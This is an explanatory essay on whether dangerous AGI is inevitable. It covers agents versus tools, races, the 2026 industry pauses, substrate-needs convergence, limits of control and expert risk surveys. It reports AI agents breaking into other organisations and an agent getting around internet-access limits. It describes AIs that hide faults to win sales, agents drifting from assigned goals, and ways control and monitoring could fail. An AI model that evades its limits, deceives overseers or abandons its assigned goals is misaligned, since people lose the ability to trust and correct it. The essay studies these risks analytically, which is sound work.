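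Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so developers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one. If so, a company that tried to sell only tools might end up with agents anyway.

Events since 2025 mostly support Branwen. OpenAI and Google were already investing heavily in agents when Bengio launched LawZero. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were found to have broken into other organisations, but neither company switched back to tools. OpenAI released a more capable model in September.

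People are still involved in the process, though, since OpenAI's research agents still needed help with many of their longer tasks. Removing a clerk from the process saves money only if the AI's mistakes cost less than the clerk does. This financial reason to keep people involved offers some protection, but it could disappear as the systems become more reliable.

The spread of agents also doesn't show that AI must have lasting goals. An agent that spends two hours fixing a bug and then stops is close to one of Drexler's bounded services. The danger grows if customers want an assistant to run a business for years, remember everything and decide for itself what to do next. There is an obvious market for that, so a safe design would probably have to do the same work or be required by law.

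### Whether AGI is possible at all

Some critics think this debate is about a machine that nobody can build. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They reason that a computer can only run mathematical models, while human intelligence comes from a body and brain that constantly interact with changing surroundings. Mathematics can describe such a system only in part, so they conclude that no computer will reproduce everything it does. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their argument does not depend on humans having souls.

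The technical part concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a gamble that is not ergodic. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, so players who start with £100 should have about £265 on average after 20 rounds. But a player with ten wins and ten losses has only £35, so the group's average greatly overstates a typical player's fortune.

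They admit that real complex systems are much harder to model than this gamble. They argue that machine learning assumes new cases will resemble the training data, but human life keeps producing cases that do not. Good results in training therefore never guarantee good results later.

That is true, but people have no such guarantee either. An experienced doctor can misjudge a new disease, and an AGI only has to match the doctor. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond well to new situations without preparation. If so, a physical system can do this, and evolution produced that system without using equations. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that training could never find another mechanism that works as well. Nobody can fully model the brain, but that doesn't prove their point, since engineers built aeroplanes without fully modelling a bird.

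They are more convincing against two common arguments that AGI must be possible. One is that physics would allow a computer to simulate a brain. They answer that someone would first need the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. The other relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. They point out that this doesn't show that training would find the right network, or that intelligence is a fixed function.

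Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. It also found that some models could reproduce published solutions from memory. But memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct programs make it look worse.

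They predict that models will fail on constantly renewed problems that developers keep out of the training data. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests this, because it puts a system into unfamiliar games whose rules it must work out, and the games used for official scores are not public. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, found that the best model scored about 0.5 per cent in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

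A rise like that in six months counts against the idea that models cannot cope with anything missing from their training. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a game has fixed rules, unlike a marriage or a war, and that developers may have trained their models on similar games. Both points are fair, but if every success can be dismissed this way, they need to say what result would change their minds. They do accept that flawed benchmarks cannot prove AGI impossible.

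Even if they are right, some danger would remain, because a system can do great harm while being less capable than people in many fields. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not need to understand marriage or war.

### Whether AI will spread slowly enough to control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more moderate reason to doubt that dangerous AI is inevitable. They accept that AI could transform society as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous,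 as in hospitals, which would give people time to notice and correct problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A system can affect the world only through the money, access and authority it has, and people usually hand these over gradually. A company would not let an AI run its factories until the AI had done smaller jobs well. They therefore put less weight on giving an AI the right goals and more on methods that engineers already use, such as limiting access, monitoring behaviour and cutting off a system that misbehaves. If they are right, the default claim is false, because ordinary care would be enough.

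McKinsey's survey fits the account of slow change. Although many more large companies were expanding their use of agents, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

The account fits AI companies much less well. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of the company's research rose steeply within six months. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, so the caution of hospitals and factories gave no protection. An agent that can break into a computer does not need anyone to give it access. And an AI with bad goals might do small jobs well because misbehaving at that stage would gain it little.

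### From possible to built

If AGI is possible, it may seem that somebody will build it sooner or later. Bostrom stated this idea more carefully in *Superintelligence* (2014) as the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

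The condition covers development in general, so banning one technology would not meet it. Suppose governments banned AGI when training one cost $10 billion and only a few companies could afford it. If faster chips and better methods then halved the cost every two years, it would fall to about $10 million in 20 years. Thousands of organisations could then afford it, and governments would have to enforce the ban on all of them.

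The conjecture is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom does not prove it, and it gives no dates. It also concerns capabilities, which people might obtain in more than one way. A safe predictor might find cures for diseases, for example, so nobody would need a dangerous agent for that, though running an army without human officers would require an agent. People can also have a capability without using it, as governments do when they know how to build far larger nuclear bombs than the ones they keep. Bostrom concludes that people should try to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones.

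Vinge argues that competition will lead rivals to build whatever one side forbids, which is a more immediate reason to expect AGI. But whether competition forces everyone to race depends on how dangerous they think AGI is.

Suppose each of two countries could build a risky AGI. If neither builds it, each keeps 50 points. If one wins a race to build it, that country gets 100 points and the other gets nothing. If one or both build it, there is also a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 900 points.

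If its rival holds back, a country can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0 from building, so it does better to hold back too and keep its 50. If its rival builds, the country can expect −90 from holding back and −45 from building too, with an even chance of winning. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. If both thought the chance of catastrophe was only 2 per cent, each would build whatever the other did, since building alone would be worth 80, more than the 50 from holding back.

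A dangerous race can therefore start even when both sides would prefer that neither built AGI. But an agreement that each side could verify would remove their reason to race, and so would a shared belief that the danger was large. So telling each country that the other will certainly build AGI could help cause the race.

### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that people restrain valuable technologies more often than talk of inevitability suggests. Her examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) include human cloning, genetic changes to babies, nuclear power, geoengineering, biological weapons and some medical research. Some of these cases resemble AI much more closely than others.

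Editing the genes of human embryos is one of her better examples, because countries might hope to gain healthier or more able citizens, yet most have barely pursued it. After a scientist in China announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, a court sent him to prison. But the gains from embryo editing would take a generation to appear, and many people find the practice repellent, whereas AI can earn money within months and millions of people already use it.

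Genetic engineering is a closer parallel to AI in that the people doing the work raised the alarm. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Research then resumed, and the rules became looser as the feared accidents did not happen. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for pausing work until safeguards are ready, but not for giving up a technology permanently.

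Several countries restricted or abandoned nuclear power after accidents, despite its economic value. Other countries kept building reactors, but this did little to undermine the restrictions, because closing reactors mostly protects a country's own people. A country that gave up AGI, however, would still be exposed to an AGI built elsewhere.

Biological weapons resemble AI more closely in this respect, because one country's weapon can threaten everyone. Most governments have joined a treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme after joining. Many armies find biological weapons hard to control and of limited use, which makes them easier to renounce than AI, which is useful for almost everything an army does. But training the most advanced models currently takes huge data centres and specialised chips that only a few companies make, so inspectors might find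 an AI project more easily than a secret weapons laboratory.

Grace also mentions that US regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for decades, even though the infections kill about 500,000 people a year. Rules and caution can clearly hold back a technology, even when doing so is unwise and many people die without it. But no rival power stood to gain much by making the vaccine first.

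These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and useful. They give much weaker support to the idea that people could hold back AGI for centuries, because none of them combines a huge commercial market, clear military value and a threat that crosses borders.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently shown that they can stop some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top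 AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions cost money, and the companies made them while rivals kept working, so some pauses are possible despite competition. But each company was responding to specific failures in its own systems, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Pausing for a few weeks to repair a fault is also in a company's interest, because a disaster would hurt its business, whereas giving up AGI for good would be a much greater sacrifice.

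Competition had already weakened one promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. Two evenly matched companies following this rule could keep racing even if both thought the race was too dangerous.

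In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control its pace. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain if one large company doesn't take part.

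Some employees have objected too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and said that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. One person who leaves can usually be replaced, so a resignation does more to warn the public than to stop the work. Employees could slow development if enough of them refused to work on it, since few people have their skills, but they have a strong financial reason to stay. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that Anthropic's move to the stock market made many of its staff millionaires or even billionaires.

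A government could bind every company in its country at once, but the US government has declined to do so. The day after Amodei's appeal, President Trump played down the need to check AI development, though Veiga reports that he accepted some regulation. According to TVW, Trump has stressed winning the race against China, signed orders to limit regulation by individual states, and chosen a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies examine advanced models before release. Under the argument from competition, a government would be expected to act this way if it thought that losing was the greater danger. China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July that AI must not evade human control, so both governments might accept limits that each could check, but neither has yet shown that it would hold back its own most advanced systems.

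An agreement not to build AGI could be useful even if it only lasted until researchers had developed a safe design. Suppose they needed 20 years, and the agreement had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting long enough, even though its chance of lasting a century would be only about 37 per cent.

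## Whether safe systems would stay safe

An agreement that allows 20 years for research solves the problem only if the resulting safe design stays safe. Defenders of the strong claim think it would not. They argue that even if developers solved alignment, the first AGI's goals matched people's, and nobody misused it, the system would still change over the years until it became a threat, and that no method could stop this.

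The most detailed argument of this kind is substrate-needs convergence. According to this argument, machines would gradually remake the Earth to suit the physical material they are made of (their substrate), until people could no longer live on it. The philosopher Forrest Landry developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises research on the limits of AI control, has defended it in many online discussions. Will Petillo summarises it clearly in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, presenting it as plausible without claiming that it is true.

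### From spare parts to an uninhabitable Earth

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts that starts with Petillo's summary, limits the argument to AI systems that form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem. Such a system would mine its own metal, make its own chips and repair its own factories without human help. No such system exists yet. Petillo treats the system as a population of parts rather than a single mind, because the argument is about how the parts change.

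The argument begins with the limits of prediction. Sensors pick up only some of what happens, and any model of the world has to be simpler than the world. An engineer can still predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, because their movements average out. But when three objects in space orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows until the forecast is useless. An AI that ran much of the world would probably face many problems in which small errors grow like this.

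Machinery that maintains itself has to keep changing. Parts wear out, replacements differ slightly, and the system learns new code from what it encounters. Some of these changes would make parts behave in ways the AI had not foreseen.

Selection then favours whichever changes help a part to last or spread. For example, a program for scheduling repairs might come, by accident, to treat machines that run the same program as slightly more urgent. Those machines would break down less, so the system would copy their software to new machines more often, and the program would spread although nobody intended it to. Even a small advantage can make a rare part common. If one part in a million spreads 1 per cent faster than the rest in each generation, its copies make up half of all the parts after about 1,390 generations, which is 116 years if a generation lasts a month.

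The AI would try to remove such parts, much as an immune system removes cancerous cells. Landry and Ellen argue that the AI must eventually fail, because protecting its original aims from selection takes more control than any system can have.

Finally, machines and living things need different conditions. Making silicon chips involves temperatures and chemicals that kill people. Self-sufficient machines would not need breathable air, so they would not share people's reason to preserve it. Machine parts that spread by digging, heating and polluting would keep doing so until the Earth could no longer support biological life.

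Petillo treats this incompatibility as uncontroversial, but it isn't enough to show that humans would go extinct. People live safely in towns around chip factories, even though a chip furnace would kill anyone inside it. Different needs lead to extinction only if the machines expand almost everywhere, and an AI that cared about people and could still control its own growth would prevent that expansion. So this step also depends on the premise that control must fail.

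### Whether control must fail

Defenders and critics agree that the premise about control is decisive. In a follow-up, *Lenses of Control*, Petillo names it as the main point of disagreement, and a reply to one critic under his first post concedes that the conclusion fails if this premise is false. Petillo has also condensed the dispute into a formula, in a comment collected in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*:

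y = x^a − x^b

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, with positive numbers being good. The exponent a sets how fast the power to control the system grows with capability, and b sets how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If a is 2 and b is 3, an AI with a capability of 10 has an effect of 100 − 1,000 = −900, but at a capability of 0.5 its effect is slightly good (0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125). A system that will outgrow its controls could therefore look safe while it is weak. If the exponents are swapped, the effect at a capability of 10 is +900. The formula makes the disagreement clear, but it gives no reason to think that b is larger than a.

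Some support comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects several results in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). One is that a controller needs a wide enough range of responses to match the disturbances it faces. Another, which Touchette and Lloyd proved, is that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could by acting blindly. If a machine is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, which is 10 bits of disorder, and acting blindly does not help, a controller that learns 7 bits can at best narrow those states to eight.

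These limits restrict how precisely any AI can control something, however intelligent it is, but keeping people alive may not require much precision. If all eight of the remaining states are safe, 7 bits are enough. Similarly, a farmer can keep a flock in a field with a fence without choosing where each sheep stands. Proving the premise about control would require showing that safety takes more information, or more responses, than an AGI could ever have.

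In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, Ellen, writing as Remmelt (2025), gives a further reason to expect failure. He argues that a control system works only through computation, while evolution works through every physical interaction between an AGI's parts and their surroundings. For example, a part might spread because of the heat it gives off, even if no program measures heat. Ellen has also argued that inspection favours the harmful changes it cannot detect, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

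This makes failure more plausible, but selection can act on everything and still be weak. A part that spreads 1 per cent faster than the others will die out if the AI finds and destroys 2 per cent of its copies in each generation. It takes over only if the AI keeps failing to detect it, and nobody has shown that some harmful part must always escape detection.

There appears to be no published proof of the premise. Petillo writes that some researchers consider the argument provable, but he leaves the proof out. When a reader asked for a link to it, a defender replied at length, asking for patience and saying that people first had to understand the overall shape of the reasoning. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* invited volunteers to write a mathematical proof with the researcher Anders Sandberg. In June 2025, Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* still listed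 a paper on the limits of control by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming.

The defenders claim that something is impossible for every system anyone could build. A claim that broad is a conjecture until it has a proof that other people can check, even though the defenders are right that an unfamiliar argument can be correct and that specialists sometimes dismiss outsiders too quickly.

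### Whether small errors build up

Critics of the argument accept that an AI would make mistakes but doubt that the mistakes must accumulate. One commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* points out that flawed people already run some complicated systems with very low failure rates. Engineers add backups and avoid pushing a system to its limits, so small errors cancel out. A more capable AI should be better at this than people.

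Digital storage is the best example for the critics. Suppose an AI keeps five copies of its aims, compares them every hour, and restores any copy that differs from the majority. Each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between repairs, and the errors are independent. The majority is corrupted only if at least three copies fail in the same hour, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

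or about once in 100,000 hours, which is roughly 11 years. With 11 copies it would happen about once in 260,000 years, and with 21 copies about once in 3.5 trillion years. A critic of Ellen's *The Control Problem* therefore argued that error-correcting codes could keep corruption near zero until the end of the universe.

The figures depend on the errors being independent. A faulty software update could reach every copy at once, and so could a misleading lesson if all the copies learned from the same data. If a fault that affects all the copies together occurs once in a million hours, the majority of 21 copies fails about once in 114 years, and adding a thousand more would not lower that rate.

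*The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* points out another weakness in replying to a similar objection. A flipped bit is easy to correct because we know what the bit should be. It is much harder to say what the correct state of an automated economy is, or which of a neural network's beliefs are mistakes. An AGI also has to keep learning, so if one copy differs from the other four, it may be corrupt or it may have learned something true, and a majority vote can't show which.

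Backups alone would not keep an AGI safe. Designers could make shared faults rarer, for example by running the copies on different hardware, updating one copy at a time, and keeping a record of the original aims that later learning cannot alter. These measures might not be enough. That depends on how often shared faults happen and whether that rate keeps falling, and a general limit on control does not determine either.

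Both sides use aircraft as evidence. One defender of the argument points to the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight, even though Boeing and its regulator had strengthened their procedures after two earlier crashes. Small oversights by different people had combined in a way that nobody checked for. But nobody died in that accident, and it made the news because such accidents are rare.

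In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo points out that engineers have become very good at preventing plane crashes but have made much less effort to control what air travel does to society. He also gives the example of the plough, which produced more food but helped bring about social classes and large-scale war, though no farmer had planned this. A low failure rate on a well-defined task is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe if its effects reach everywhere. But people sometimes correct side effects after noticing them, as when governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An aligned AI would have a reason to look for side effects that harm people.

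An aligned AGI might also shut itself down before it became dangerous, if it accepted the argument that it could not stay safe. If people can work this out, an AGI that cares about them could too. One commenter compares it to a villager who learns that he is turning into a werewolf and would rather die than kill his neighbours. Defenders of the argument answer that altered parts of the AGI might resist by then, and that a partial shutdown would leave behind the parts that were hardest to stop. This worry is reasonable for an AI that already runs factories around the world, but it applies much less to one still inside a laboratory, as the same discussion acknowledges.

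Even if control must fail eventually, it matters when. Another commenter suspected that any proof would rely on infinite time, in which everything possible happens. *Limits to Control*, a page of definitions for this field of research, defines "long term" as forever in theory but hundreds of years in practice. Landry has estimated that extinction would take less than 500 years, which would make the danger far more urgent. But such an estimate needs realistic figures for how often parts change, how much faster the altered ones spread, and how many the AI catches. Nobody has those figures, because the machine ecosystem does not exist. The length of a generation also matters, since the part with a 1 per cent advantage takes over in less than four years if a generation lasts a day, but in 1,390 years if it lasts a year.

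### What undecidability shows

Some people look to computer science for a proof that AI cannot be kept safe. According to Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no method can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a particular way, unless every program or no program behaves that way.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no algorithm could always tell whether a superintelligence would harm people. The same construction shows that no checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever open a dam's floodgates. If such a checker existed, an engineer could take a program unrelated to the dam and add a final instruction to open the floodgates. The new program would open them only if the original finished, so the checker could reveal whether any program ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that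 no method can do this for every program.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but a checker can be useful without doing that. It could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell", and a developer could run only the programs it had proved safe. The developer would reject many harmless programs but would never run a dangerous one, as long as the proofs covered everything that mattered.

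Programmers already verify particular programs. In 2009 a team in Australia published a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. Rice's theorem didn't prevent this, because the team only had to prove something about one program, which they had written with a proof in mind.

Doing the same for an AGI would be far harder. The verified part of seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, whereas a large AI model contains billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows what most of them do. Nobody has written a precise specification of "harmless to people". A proof about software also depends on assumptions about the world outside the computer, which may be wrong. And a system that rewrote itself would need a new proof for each version, or a rule that let it make only changes it could prove safe. These problems may take a very long time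 to solve, and perhaps nobody will solve them, but they do not follow from Rice's theorem.

### Competition between AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also applies natural selection to AI. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers whole systems competing for use, whereas Landry considers parts changing inside one system. Natural selection requires only that things vary and pass on their traits, and that some traits spread better than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers copy and modify the ones that succeed. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to choose systems that get results, which he thinks will favour AIs that deceive people and gain power.

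For example, one company might sell an AI that stops a production line whenever it finds a possible safety fault, while a rival's AI hides minor faults and keeps the line running. If factory owners see only how much each AI produces, they will buy the one that hides faults and other developers will copy it, so deception can spread even if nobody wants a deceptive AI.

However, people do much of the selecting, and they can select for other traits. Farmers could see which cattle were dangerous, so they bred them to be calmer than their wild ancestors. If inspectors regularly found hidden faults and courts fined the factories, the honest AI would sell better. Selection makes AIs more dangerous mainly where buyers cannot see the harm or where someone else suffers it. Both conditions are common, so Hendrycks's argument is serious.

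He does not call the outcome unavoidable, and he proposes designing AIs' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. His argument depends on strong competition and weak oversight, which is more plausible than the claim that oversight must fail under all conditions. The argument supports the default claim, but would support the strong claim only if nobody could ever restrain the competition.

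### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of civilisation while every AI kept the goals it started with. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to serve people.

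A government that gets 80 per cent of its income from taxes on wages would soon run out of money if its citizens went on strike, so it has to listen to them. If taxes on AI companies later provided 95 per cent of its income, it could ignore a general strike for years. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often answer less to their citizens. Losing power in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. Companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence laws in ways that reduce workers' power further.

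Each AI in this scenario might do exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each one separately would not solve the problem. Not everyone would count this as general AI itself becoming a threat, and it is less obviously an existential catastrophe than extinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe, and that people might end up unable to meet even their basic needs.

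One objection is that people would keep their votes and property and have capable AI advisers to warn them. Millions of shareholders already live off companies they could not run. But votes and property have value only while somebody enforces them, and the people who controlled the police and army might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

This route to catastrophe would be slow and visible, so people would have more chances to stop it than they would a sudden attack. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, and strengthening people's control over institutions. If such measures could work, the process is preventable. They would be hardest to introduce late, because by then the people who needed them would have little power to demand them.

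### Goal drift in AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether today's agents keep their goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading task, then pressured them to pursue competing goals. Every model drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words). As the record of the task got longer, agents became more likely to copy patterns from earlier in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

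*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon and colleagues, 2026) used the same trading task and found that newer models mostly resisted the pressure. But many of them drifted when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. If a company gave five capable agents the same corrupted record, they might all make the same error, and a majority vote among them might not reveal it.

The tests provide little evidence about lasting changes in a system's goals. The models did not learn permanently from the task, so an operator could remove the drift by starting again with an empty record, much as Turing's mechanic could return a faulty machine to an earlier state. An AGI that had learned continuously for ten years would be harder to reset, because a reset would also erase ten years of useful knowledge. The newer models' better results are evidence against the idea that drift must get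 worse as systems become more capable, but a short trading exercise is a poor guide to what happens over centuries.

### Whether human values would drift too

Most of these arguments use people's current values as the standard for judging a changing AI. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023) that our human descendants would also drift from our values over long periods. Value drift, a gradual change in what a system or a society pursues, has been common in history. Many Europeans in 1500 would have been horrified by a society that let people choose their own religion or none. By 2500, people may live in ways that would horrify us, even if nobody builds an AGI.

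Hanson's reply is a good answer to the view that AI would be a catastrophe simply because its values would eventually differ from ours. By that standard, a future without AI would probably be a catastrophe too, since human values also change. Anyone who blames AI has to name a danger that ordinary human change does not bring.

AI values might drift faster than human values. If a human generation lasts 25 years and developers replaced their AI systems every six months, a century would contain four human generations and 200 AI generations. If each generation drifted by the same amount, AI values would move as far in two years as human values do in a hundred. People would then have to live under AI values that changed several times within their own lives, with little time to notice and correct a mistake.

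Human drift also has limits that might not apply to machines. Our descendants will need food and air as long as they are biological, however strange their beliefs become. Petillo uses this point in *Lenses of Control* to answer the objection that substrate-needs convergence would doom humanity even without AI. People who ruin their environment suffer for it, which gives them a reason to stop, but self-sufficient machines would not suffer in the same way. An aligned AI, however, would start out caring about people, which would give it a different reason to protect living things. So the missing limit is dangerous only if drift wears that concern away, and the claim that it must is the same unproved premise about control.

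Human generations also usually hand over power without killing the people who came before them. Hanson is willing to regard AIs as our descendants and questions why we should favour biological ones. Someone could agree with him about the distant future and still object to a change that killed the people alive at the time or replaced them with machines that could not enjoy anything.

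## What experts believe about the threat

In the largest surveys, the typical AI researcher gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that AI will cause something as bad as human extinction, but individual answers run from 0 to 100 per cent. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the surveys differ in their respondents, definitions of catastrophe and time frames.

### The first polls

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups of experts, and 170 replied. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run. The experts expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of machines reaching that level, and gave about a one in three chance that the long-run outcome for humanity would be bad or extremely bad (Müller and Bostrom,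 *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 that many of these respondents came from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI. He polled 193 fellows of a leading professional society for AI research, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

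That November, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Someone who expects it in 40 years may still think it will be very dangerous. They were right, and the exchange is now mainly useful as a warning against treating forecasts of timing as forecasts of danger.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has run the longest series of surveys. It writes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and asks, among other things, when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter standard than AGI.

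| Answers collected | Researchers | Response rate | Median chance of catastrophe | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

In the first survey, conducted in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers divided their probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The median was 5 per cent for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and 20 per cent for "extremely good". The question about catastrophe changed in later surveys. Half the researchers also thought I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion had at most a 40 per cent chance of being broadly correct.

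The later surveys kept that question and added one about the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That outcome is close to an existential catastrophe, and the question sets no date for it. The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave estimates ranging from 0 to 100 per cent, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

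AI Impacts published its newest survey results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

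The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 0, 1, 10, 25 and 60 per cent, the median would be 10 per cent and the mean about 19 per cent. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That fairly describes the numbers, but researchers do agree on some practical questions.

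### Problems with wording and sampling

The wording of a survey question affects the answers in ways that are hard to justify. In 2023 AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5 per cent for the general version and for one limited to the next 100 years, but 10 per cent for one limited to catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. The general version includes those catastrophes, so a consistent group would have given it at least as high a median. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

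The forecast dates seem inconsistent. In the December 2024 answers, researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every job, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

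According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the main result holds when the wording of the question changes. Every researcher who finished the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and the four wordings produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the typical respondent would not say 0.1 or 50 per cent, but it doesn't show that the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is meaningful.

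The apparent doubling of the median in the latest survey, from 5 to 10 per cent, may reflect a small change in opinion. Across the three extinction questions, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if two in every hundred had said 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would probably have stayed at 5.

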